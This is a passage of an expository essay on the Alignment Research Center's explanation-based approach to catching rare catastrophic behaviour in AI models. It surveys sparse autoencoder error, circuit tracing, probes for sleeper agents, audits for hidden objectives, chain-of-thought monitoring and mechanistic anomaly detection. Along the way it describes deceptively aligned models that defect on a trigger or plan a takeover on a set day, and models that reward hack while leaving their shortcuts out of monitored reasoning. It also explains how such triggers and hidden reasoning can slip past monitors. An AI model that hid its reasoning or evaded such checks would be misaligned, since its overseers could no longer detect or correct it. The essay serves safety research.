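Training makes the problem worse because it removes the triggers that are common enough to be worth including in an explanation. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a deceptively aligned model with a safe one that behaves almost identically. The two differ only on what ARC calls defection triggers, which are inputs with clues that the model is no longer in training. If the models differed often, training would repeatedly expose the bad behaviour and remove it. For a training set that grows in proportion to the model, ARC's threshold is roughly one disagreement in every N inputs, where N is the number of weights in the model.

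If a model has a trillion weights and is trained on a trillion examples, a trigger that survives training should be rarer than about one in a trillion. At that rate, leaving the trigger out of an explanation worsens its score by about 41 bits over the entire training set. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so describing a three-token trigger phrase would take about 48 bits, more than the 41 gained by including it. An explanation scored on the training data can therefore miss a behaviour rare enough to survive training.

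### The lethality feature

ARC encountered this problem in its work on features, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that stand for something, such as French text or a mention of a weapon. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They train it on activity recorded from ordinary inputs. ARC warns that if those inputs include no catastrophes, the autoencoder may not learn the features that would reveal one.

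More data would help only if it contained catastrophes. ARC therefore designed a variant that starts from a mathematical description of the inputs instead of learning from recorded activity. It calculates how well a set of features describes the activity the inputs would produce. Because the description is broad enough to give catastrophic inputs some small probability, the calculation can in principle account for events that no sample would ever contain.

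A second problem is that the calculated quantity is still an average over inputs. ARC gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might be very informative about whether the model will do something catastrophic, yet almost useless for describing the model's activity on a typical input. A method that minimises average error will tend to leave this feature out if another would describe ordinary text slightly better. ARC wanted a different score, more sensitive to whatever affects the probability of catastrophe, and listed how to define it precisely as a major open question. Current interpretability tools mostly learn from ordinary data, and researchers have measured how much these tools leave unexplained.

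The natural remedy is to change the score so that rare but dangerous behaviour counts for more. In 2024 ARC called this capacity allocation and wanted a score that would require an explanation to be good only where its quality bears on catastrophe. One version first finds a general explanation of the model's performance and then adjusts it to focus on the rare, dangerous cases, much as developers fine-tune a general model for a specific task. Another attaches a catastrophe detector to the model and explains why the detector so rarely responds.

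In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who had left ARC that January, doubts that such a score exists. It would have to reward an account of the model's scheming, even though that account doesn't help predict performance, without also rewarding accounts of countless other things that don't affect performance. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. A search that was rewarded for connecting the two facts could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything about deception. A catastrophe detector would at least give the search something to work backwards from, but Matolcsi says ARC had no actual plan for working backwards in this way.

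By 2026 ARC had changed its approach. In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC no longer seemed to need capacity allocation for the model's own computation. The new aim is a single explanation of all the structure the model learns, regardless of the question being asked. This would make premise 4 false, since the structure behind a trigger is part of what the model learned. But it gives up the hope of an explanation that takes less work because it covers only dangerous behaviour.

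### When the mechanism runs on every input

Deceptive alignment seems at first to be an exception to the argument, because a deceptively aligned model doesn't need a separate mechanism that sits idle until a trigger appears. It may reason on every input that it should behave well for now, because bad behaviour would lead its developers to retrain it. A full explanation of its good behaviour in training would then include this deceptive reasoning.

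A defender of ARC's plan argued in the same discussion that training somehow settles which facts a model memorises, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", and which it derives from more general knowledge, such as that apples fall. If the search for explanations works in parallel with training, it should take as given only the facts that the model memorises. The defender concluded that, because a deceptive model reaches its good behaviour by reasoning, the explanation should show that reasoning too.

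A weak explanation can fit every test by treating the behaviour itself as a basic fact. For example, the statement "when asked to behave nicely, the model does so" can match every test result even if the model is deceptive. In 2026, ARC responded that this statement only looks simple. Spelled out for a particular model, it is about as complicated as the model itself, so under a score that rewards simple facts, it should be rejected in favour of the smaller facts and computations that produce the behaviour.

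This answer is persuasive about the model's behaviour as a whole but less so about one step within it. Suppose the model checks on every input whether the year is 2032 or later and, if so, stops cooperating. On the training data, the check always returns "no". Replacing the entire check with the constant "no" makes an explanation shorter without changing its predictions on those data. ARC described a similar case in 2022, in which a video-predicting model gives accurate answers in training only to survive. Its answers on the training data vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. An explanation of the variation can trace every answer to a belief and leave out the decision.

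So the harmful mechanism may be active on every typical input and still contribute nothing to the score. A trigger can affect the score only if the outcome of the check for it varies in the data, and that outcome hardly ever varies in a model that behaves well throughout training.

### Noise and structure

Every practical explanation leaves something out, and most of what it leaves out is probably harmless. Suppose two models each have an unexplained behaviour on one input in a billion. In the first, rounding errors add up and the model prints gibberish. In the second, a certain phrase makes the model help its user build a weapon. The explanation is the same for both and gives the right overall rate, so the missing part amounts to about 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ bits per input in both cases.

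Premise 3 is false for the first model. Training built no mechanism that a trigger could activate, so there is no knowledge for the explanation to leave out, and premise 5 doesn't apply. If the users change from English speakers to Spanish speakers, the rounding errors should remain about as rare, because they have little to do with what the text is about. By contrast, the second model's failure rate could rise from one in a billion to one in ten within a day if somebody publishes its trigger phrase.

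A high score can't distinguish these models, even if it is measured perfectly. The score depends only on how often the behaviour occurs and what probability the explanation gave it, not on what causes the behaviour or how often that cause would appear among different inputs.

You can't tell from a cause's size whether it is dangerous either. In ARC's vault example, suppose that a billion different rules about how objects persist each account for a billionth of the cases in which the diamond appears safe, and that tampering with the camera accounts for another billionth. If you ignore causes this small, you miss the tampering, but treating them all as suspect would also flag honest predictions that rely on one of these rules.

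ARC argues that a catastrophic action is so complicated that a model is very unlikely to take one by accident. Random errors mostly produce nonsense. If so, the problem is somewhat easier, because developers only need to notice any condition under which the model would act catastrophically on purpose and don't need to account for every error.

ARC also gives an example of why it matters whether the remainder is random. Suppose a model acts catastrophically whenever its input meets every condition on a list. Each condition concerns three yes-or-no properties of the input and fails for only one of their eight combinations. If there are 200 conditions and nobody knows any connection between them, a reasonable estimate of the chance that an input meets them all is (7/8)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². This estimate is correct on average for lists chosen at random.

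But training may have selected the list so that a single property, present in half of all inputs, satisfies every condition. The estimate is then far too low, as it was for the three conditions that one phrase made true together. ARC hopes that whatever information training used to select the list is also available to a search that uses no more compute than training did.

An explanation can also miss structure that isn't visible in any one part of a network. In another of ARC's examples, the first layer of a network takes an input x, scrambles it into a yes-or-no answer h(x), and passes on both x and h(x). The next layer computes h(x) again and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. But if h is complicated enough, an explanation that works layer by layer can't connect h(x) to x, so it treats each answer as a separate coin toss and predicts agreement half the time. What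 the explanation leaves out of each layer looks like pure noise, but it is the same in both layers. An explanation that includes the fact that both layers perform the same calculation can predict the agreement correctly without predicting h(x).

A standard mathematical idea makes the distinction more precise. One can describe any object in two parts, by naming a set that contains it and then identifying which member it is. All the structure should go into the first part, so that the second looks random. The length of the first part is called the object's sophistication. For a string of 1,000 random bits, the first part need only be "1,000 bits", and the second lists them all. If the last 500 bits repeat the first 500, the first part can include that rule, and the second needs only 500 bits. On this view, an unexplained remainder is harmless noise if it belongs entirely to the second part.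 ARC uses this idea as a guide to what explanations should contain, but in 2026 it acknowledged that it didn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial case.

The 23-bit explanation of the circuit leaves no further pattern to find, except by accident, because the Alignment Research Center built one half of the circuit by choosing gates at random and the other by copying and reversing the first. More generally, the center proposes comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, both measured in bits. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, but if the total surprise is larger, the explanation is probably missing some structure.

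ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, applies this comparison to a ten-weight network trained to pick out the smaller of two numbers. The network fails on about one pair in 13,000. The explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for some comparisons between computed quantities, and 22 to check that two pairs of quantities are equal to within about one part in 2,000. These near-equalities determine how often the network fails, so more than half of the 40 bits concern the precision that makes failures rare. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, and considers the network fully understood. It has not yet fully understood a network with 432 weights.

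For a large model, the comparison would have to be very precise. A trillion weights of 16 bits each hold 16 trillion bits, so at most 16 trillion bits of optimisation went into selecting them. A trigger that takes 1,000 bits to describe is one part in 16 billion of that limit. Unless developers could measure both sides that accurately, a model with the trigger and a model without it would look equally well explained.

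Inspecting a model's weights may not reveal rare behaviour either. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study attackers who alter a function on one trigger input and leave it the same almost everywhere else. Earlier researchers had shown how to plant a backdoor using digital signatures. Anyone with the secret key can slightly change any input so that the model behaves differently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can tell the altered model from an ordinary one without the key, even with full access to the weights, so the planted structure looks like noise.

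ARC doesn't expect ordinary training to produce anything as precise as the planted backdoor, but it takes seriously the possibility of looser concealment, since people already find most trained networks very hard to read. Someone who observes training has an advantage over someone who sees only the finished model. The planted backdoor is easy to find with the attacker's secret key, and a record of training might similarly help find a trigger that arose by itself. ARC's plan in 2026 is therefore to record structure as training adds it to the weights.

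ARC is less strict about the data. It is willing to learn from samples how often people ask for help with homework, for example, because the world hasn't been adjusted to look good to the developers. But training adjusts the model's weights to make the model look good to them, so ARC is unwilling to assume that whatever it can't explain in the weights is noise.

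## What current interpretability tools leave unexplained

Nobody has yet built the kind of explanation ARC wants for a large model. Interpretability researchers have built weaker ones and measured how much they leave unexplained. Some have also checked whether an explanation that fits a model on familiar inputs still fits it on new ones, which partly tests ARC's argument.

### Sparse autoencoders and their error

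When a language model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. These lists are what a sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild from its dictionary of features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a version that uses only the k strongest features. If x is the list of activations, an encoder computes

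z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),

which gives every feature a strength and then sets all but the k largest to zero. A decoder adds up the remaining features in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activity that the features don't capture. Researchers still train autoencoders for accuracy and sparsity in much the same way, as in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

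The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million features. To measure how much it missed, they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer, about five-sixths of the way through the network, with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the reconstruction with setting all the activations at that layer to zero. Zeroing them damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's average loss in predicting the next token is 2 bits normally, 12 bits with the activations set to zero, and 2.18 bits with the reconstruction. The score is then (12 − 2.18)/(12 − 2), or 98.2%. But large models improve so slowly with more training that the extra 0.18 bits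 could correspond to a tenfold difference in training computation.

The 10% figure is an average over ordinary text, so rare behaviour hardly affects it, and it doesn't show which abilities the reconstruction lost. Nor does it mean that the features contain a tenth of what GPT-4 knows. It also covers only one layer, whereas an explanation of the whole network would have to account for every layer.

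A larger dictionary reduces an autoencoder's error only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 autoencoders, in which one term shrinks as the dictionary grows and another depends only on k, the number of features active at a time. When k is 32, the formula gives an error of about 30% of the variance in the activations for a dictionary of 16 million features, and about 20% for an infinitely large one. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain noise or other kinds of structure that such features can't capture. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

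Even zero reconstruction error would not guarantee an explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible list of activations. It would then reconstruct each list perfectly with a single active feature, but it would explain the model no better than a table of its outputs.

People can lose more information when they interpret the features. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" scored well on an automated test because it covers every case in which the feature is active. It also covers many cases in which the feature is inactive, but these had little effect on the score.

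### What the error contains

A safety check could ignore the part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct if that part were only noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined these errors in autoencoders for three open models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They collected about 247,000 lists of activations from ordinary text, used 150,000 to fit a linear formula that predicts the error from the activations, and tested the formula on the rest.

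The formula predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. An autoencoder therefore consistently leaves out some parts of the activity. Larger dictionaries had less of this predictable error, which suggests that the predictable error includes features the smaller dictionaries had not yet learned.

In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the rest of the error stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active features didn't change. Engels and colleagues also tried a slower method that searches for the best features for each input instead of relying on a fixed encoder. It reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed this remaining part.

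The model appears to use both parts. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to how much they added. Noise should not help a model predict text, so the error must contain information that later layers use. The experiment doesn't show what this information is, or whether any of it matters for safety.

Larger autoencoders also struggle mostly with the same passages as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues cite earlier Anthropic work on features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, which found that how often a concept occurred predicted whether an autoencoder had learned a feature for it. This is what we would expect from ARC's argument about average scores.

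### Error nodes

An autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a model but not how one step leads to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tried to follow the steps from a prompt to the next token in a small 18-layer model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

A transformer layer consists mainly of attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained networks called cross-layer transcoders to predict the output of every MLP in a model, using only a small number of features at a time. The average error was about 11.5% for a small model, with 10 million features, and 21.7% for Haiku, with 30 million.

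When the transcoder replaced the small model's MLPs, the most likely next token was the same as the original model's in half of the test cases. These cases were harder than average because they included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt and keep the attention patterns fixed. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model, but it would do so even if the features explained nothing, because the corrections would supply whatever the features missed.

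An attribution graph displays the result, with arrows showing how strongly each feature affects other features and the output. The corrections appear as error nodes. These have arrows leading out but none leading in, so anyone who traces a cause back to an error node has to stop there. In one example graph, paths that start at the prompt account for 61% of the influence on the output, and the rest starts at error nodes.

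In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, someone asks Haiku to write a program that searches for passwords, but disguises the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refuses, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request as harmful. Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the prompt is very unlike ordinary text. However, people trying to get past a model's safeguards have good reason to write such prompts.

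A graph can have few error nodes and still leave out the most important step, because some gaps don't produce error nodes. For example, when Haiku answers "(B) 1945" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B beside the correct option. It doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct, because that step depends on attention, which the method takes as given.

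The graphs also show only active features, but a model may act as it does because a feature is inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when it recognises a name, and a graph of an invented answer may omit these inactive features. A graph could also miss a check for whether the year is 2032 if the result is always "no".

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features and measuring the effects in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but became less accurate over later layers. The team warns that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute something different from the model and fail on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers from several organisations have since replicated and extended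 the method, according to the interpretability site Neuronpedia.

### Simplified models on new inputs

That warning describes the failure ARC expects. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested for it directly in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict the type of each closing bracket, even when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

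The trained models were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting. Attention in the second layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in several ways and compared each simplified model with the original.

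One method keeps only the directions in which the vectors used to compute attention vary most across a sample of 1,000 training strings. Another replaces attention spread over several earlier brackets with attention to a single bracket.

| Simplification | Familiar patterns | New patterns | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only four directions | Nearly always the same prediction | Often a different prediction | Often a different prediction |
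| Attend to a single bracket | Close match | Close match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

The four-direction version of the model matched the original almost perfectly on familiar patterns, but it could not handle new patterns as the original could. A researcher who tested it only on familiar patterns would have missed this failure. The directions that Friedman and colleagues removed varied little on familiar strings, but the model needed them for unfamiliar ones. Even with eight directions, the simplified model failed on some strings that the original got right.

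The single-bracket version was wrong in the opposite direction, so anyone who relied on it would have expected the original model to handle deep nesting better than it did. This error is worse for safety because it makes a model look more reliable than it is.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions with at most three levels of nesting, then tested them on more deeply nested Java and on other programming languages. The simplified models again matched the originals less well on the new inputs. The gap was larger where the model had to use one particular piece of information precisely, and smaller where many local clues pointed to the same answer. It would plausibly be larger for a trigger too, since a single phrase or date decides what the model does.

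*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple example of how a simplified explanation can miss something a model has learned. A small network had learned to recognise an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variation in its representations, the network still recognised the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four directions. The network had learned both features well, but the easy one accounted for more of the variation.

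Sparse autoencoders can also fail on combinations of concepts that were absent from their training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) includes an example with three underlying concepts, where the training data contains concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. An autoencoder fails to reconstruct the activity on inputs that combine 1 and 3, even if the researchers supply the correct concepts in training. A method that computes the best combination of features separately for each input succeeds. Engels and colleagues gained only a few percentage points from such a method on ordinary text, so tests on ordinary text may understate how much a fixed encoder loses on other inputs.

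Users of an explanation can sometimes detect that it no longer fits. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used an autoencoder's features to improve an image classifier. This worked when the features suited the images but could do harm on a different kind of image. Measuring the reconstruction error and leaving the classifier alone when the error was high avoided much of the harm. A similar check would probably have flagged the disguised request for a password-stealing program. It would be less useful for something like ARC's lethality feature, because the total error could stay low even if the explanation left that feature out.

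All these experiments support one step of ARC's argument, that a simplified model can closely match the original on familiar inputs yet differ in important ways on new ones. They don't show that an explanation must contain everything the model has learned. None of the simplified models came from the kind of search that ARC proposes, and the new inputs tested ordinary skill rather than deception.

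### What a model leaves out of its written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this text, without special tools, as an explanation of what the model is doing. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of stronger models working on programming tasks. GPT-4o was good at detecting reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. It did far better when it read the reasoning than when it saw only the models' actions and outputs.

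This is good evidence that an overseer doesn't always need to be as capable as the model it oversees. GPT-4o didn't have to find the shortcuts itself, because the stronger model wrote about them. The method works only as long as models keep writing about their shortcuts.

Google accidentally found that a model can become less likely to mention its shortcuts when a penalty for them also reaches its written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe the training run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%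 to 36.4%.

If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones became about four times as common. Developers who counted only mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where developers hid the reasoning from the scoring, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the scoring's pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall in mentions.

Even at the start, the written explanation left out about one shortcut in nine. The penalty then made it less complete where developers most needed it. A formal explanation could fail similarly if developers trained a model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. Training would reduce the causes of catastrophe that the explanation covers, but might not affect, or might even favour, the causes it misses.

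Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model on a benchmark called CoTControl. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't yet exist. This ability makes harmless-looking reasoning less reassuring, though it doesn't show that a model uses it to hide anything.

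Future models may put less of their reasoning into words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) collects press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. A monitor that reads only text can't check that part of the reasoning.

### Probes and audits

The best evidence against ARC's demand is that researchers have detected deception while explaining little of the model. They often use a linear probe, one of the weakest possible explanations, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and flags possible deception when the sum is high.

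*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) tested probes on models that researchers at Anthropic had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One of these models wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. To build a probe, MacDiarmid and colleagues compared a model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Given one input with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the input with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time.

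The probe's success is surprising because a weak explanation might be expected to miss this kind of trigger. The probe didn't need to include the trigger, since the model's activity changed in an easily visible way whenever the trigger appeared. But MacDiarmid and colleagues knew which inputs contained triggers, so they could check that the probe worked. They caution that the models' training may have made the change unusually easy to detect, and that naturally arising deception might look different.

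A probe also works only once the trigger appears. It could flag a deployed model when the model first encounters the year 2024, perhaps in time to stop the damage, but developers can't use it beforehand to learn that such a trigger exists or how often it will come up.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested probes on more realistic cases, such as a model that hides insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught between 95 and 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still judged them too weak to serve as a robust defence. If only one response in a billion were deceptive, this threshold would produce about ten million false alarms for every real case.

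Probes may also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* shows why this can happen when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Different combinations of concepts can then produce the same activations. If one combination is dangerous and another is harmless, no probe that reads those activations can tell them apart.

Audits use many tools at once. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to audit it. They first taught the model about supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others that training had never rewarded. The teams did not know the aim or how the model had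 acquired it.

Three teams found the model's hidden aim using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim. So a sparse autoencoder can help to expose a hidden aim even though it leaves much of the model unexplained.

This aim was easier to find than a rare trigger would be, because it affected many ordinary answers and the training data contained documents about the flaws the model exploited. If a model developed a harmful aim by itself, its training data might contain no such documents, and if the aim affected its behaviour only once it detected that it was out of training, ordinary conversations might show no sign of it.

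Developers already rely on audits when judging whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) uses an audit to support the claim that the company's models have no consistent dangerous goals. It also discusses whether deception could distort the audit's results, as well as trials on models with planted flaws.

Such trials can show that a method works, but they are a poor measure of how often it fails. If auditors found all 20 of 20 planted aims, they could still be missing up to about 14% of aims like these, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even this limit applies only if the aims that arise in training resemble the planted ones, and researchers can plant only the kinds of deception they have thought of.

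## Detecting when a good result has an unusual cause

Audits examine a model before people rely on it. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks each good-looking result while the model is in use, to find out whether it came about in the usual way. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who worked on the idea at ARC, compared it to quality control. A factory that doesn't know every way its products can fail can still measure each item and reject any that are far from average. But measuring results wouldn't catch a well-hidden theft from the vault, because the camera footage would look the same as on an ordinary night, so ARC wants to compare the causes of the results.

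### The procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the result is good and people are confident that nothing improper produced it.
2. Find an explanation, π, of why the model produces the good result in these cases.
3. When the model produces a good result on a new input, test whether π accounts for that result too.
4. If it doesn't, flag the input, so that people can block the action or investigate.

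ARC illustrates the third step with a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. In the trusted cases, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. After the swap, it stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built a fake that reflects light the same way. The original explanation no longer applies, because it depends on the atoms staying in place. It would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the swap was an enormous disturbance that the robber engineered to leave the same arrangement behind.

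A model can process an ordinary input abnormally, and a strange input doesn't always cause abnormal processing. For example, Xu would not want to flag a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than ever before, as long as it adds them by the same method.

In their 2024 paper on heuristic estimators, Christiano and colleagues give a semi-formal version. Let L(x, M(x)) be the model's loss on input x, a number that is low when the result looks good. First, find an explanation π for which

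G(E[L(x, M(x))] | π), with x drawn from D,

is low. Without any explanation, G should treat the model like a network with random weights and estimate a high loss, so a low estimate means that π accounts for the model's success. Next, take a new input x* on which the model's actual loss is low, and compute

G(L(x*, M(x*)) | π).

If this estimate is also low, the reasons the model usually succeeds apply to the new case. If the estimate is high even though the true loss is low, x* is a mechanistic anomaly.

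Estimating the loss using only the reasons in π is useful even though anyone could find the true loss by running the model, because a gap between the two is a sign that something outside π produced the result. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a financial assistant that usually has a low loss because it makes good investments. On one input, it has a low loss because it launders money in a way that L does not detect. An explanation based on good investments would not predict the low loss on that input.

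### When the explanation is too general

An explanation that accounts for every trusted case is still useless for detecting tampering if it accounts for tampering equally well. Matolcsi's example, from the vault scenario, is that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond. This explains the result by the AI's purpose, so it predicts a low loss whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the pictures, and the detector never flags anything.

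Explanations by purpose can also reappear at a later step. Suppose the AI protects the vault by building a second AI or hiring people. The explanation might describe the first AI's reasoning in detail, then rely on the second AI being competent and wanting the cameras to show a diamond. Matolcsi considers such an explanation very dangerous because it again fits both honest protection and tampering.

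Christiano agreed in 2026 that people would be uncertain whether the second AI was aligned, and added that the first AI would be uncertain too. ARC hopes to develop techniques that both human researchers and AIs doing research can use, but it doesn't promise that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning the systems it builds.

This reply fits ARC's rule that an explanation should contain what the model knows. If the first AI can't tell whether its successor will tamper with the cameras, it has no knowledge of tampering that the explanation could omit. But if it chose that successor because it expected tampering, the explanation has to include that expectation. A step that mentions only the successor's purpose would leave it out.

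Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) raises a similar problem for deceptive alignment. A model may behave well in training and later turn on its developers for the same reason, that each action was the best one available for gaining power. The later action would differ even less from the model's earlier behavior if the model had already done small harmful things in training that nobody noticed.

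Xu answers this kind of objection by describing the model's reasoning in more detail. Suppose a model plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and its developers train it only on days 1 to 40. A detailed explanation of its good behaviour must include the fact that its check for day 50 always returns "no". So when the check returns "yes" on day 50, that part of the explanation fails, and the detector flags the case even if nobody can tell what the model is about to do.

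This works only if the explanation includes the check, but a score based on typical inputs gives little reason to include it. If the explanation left it out, a takeover that looked good on the sensors would not be flagged.

### When the explanation leaves too much out

Suppose the cameras show the diamond in a million harmless cases and in ten cases of tampering, and people have time to investigate about a hundred alarms. The table uses these invented numbers to show how the explanation and the threshold affect the outcome.

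| Explanation | Harmless cases it accounts for | Cases flagged | False alarms | Tampering caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By purpose | All | Everything unexplained | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Partial | 99% | Everything unexplained | 10,000 | 10 of 10 |
| Partial | 99% | The 100 least explained | About 100 | About 0.1 of 10, on average |
| More complete | 99.99% | Everything unexplained | 100 | 10 of 10 |

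The partial explanation accounts for none of the tampering in the ten thefts, as it should, but it also fails to account for 10,000 harmless cases. If people investigate everything it leaves unexplained, only about one alarm in a thousand will be a theft. If they raise the threshold until there are 100 alarms, they will probably miss all ten thefts, assuming the thefts stand out no more than the unexplained harmless cases do. Even if each theft were ten times as likely as an unexplained harmless case to exceed the threshold, they would catch only about one of the ten.

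The more complete explanation reduces false alarms to a manageable number without raising the threshold, because it accounts for more of the harmless cases but still doesn't account for the thefts. A detector therefore needs an explanation that covers nearly all the ways the model normally succeeds, but is specific enough not to cover tampering.

### Treating everything unexplained as suspect

If the model knows how to tamper, a full explanation of the model would cover tampering. ARC points out that tampering may have a small probability even on the trusted inputs, so the best explanation of the good results would include it alongside the ordinary reasons. The detector therefore needs a way to set aside the parts of the explanation that might involve tampering, without knowing which parts do.

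ARC proposes a worst-case test. It uses a small number ε, chosen to be larger than the share of the trusted results that bad mechanisms could account for. A part of the explanation is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the good results in the trusted cases. On a new input, the test searches for the plausibly good part that accounts for the result least well. If that part fails to account for the result, the test flags the result as suspect.

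In the simplest case, the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., p_N. A set of reasons S is plausibly good if

Σ p_k over the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + ... + p_N).

The detector can leave out any single reason that accounts for at most ε of the total, and it flags every case that depends on that reason.

For example, suppose that in 90% of trusted cases nobody tries to steal the diamond, and that in the rest one of 100 different defences stops the thief, each in about 0.1% of cases. If ε is 0.2%, the detector can leave out any one defence, so it flags every case that depends on a defence, about 10% of the total. If ε is 0.05%, it must include every defence, and these false alarms disappear. But if tampering caused 0.06% of the supposedly trusted results, the detector would also have to include tampering at this lower ε, and would accept it as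 normal.

The method also needs limits on what counts as a part of the explanation. If a part could cover an arbitrary list of cases, the detector could always drop the case it was checking, and would flag everything.

Xu expects few false alarms while new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If a mechanism never appeared in a million trusted cases, it probably occurs in no more than about one case in a million. But there may be many such rare mechanisms, and the chance of meeting any one of them could be much higher. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics, the chance that the next case depends on a new mechanism is roughly the share of past cases whose mechanism appeared only once. If 10,000 of the million trusted cases each depended on a mechanism that appeared in no other case, about one new case in a hundred would raise an alarm, as with the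 partial explanation in the table.

Distribution shift makes false alarms more common. Xu gives the example of a model that never saw a date after 2023 in training and is then used in 2024. The new date is harmless, but a detector that flags everything new would treat it like the change on day 50.

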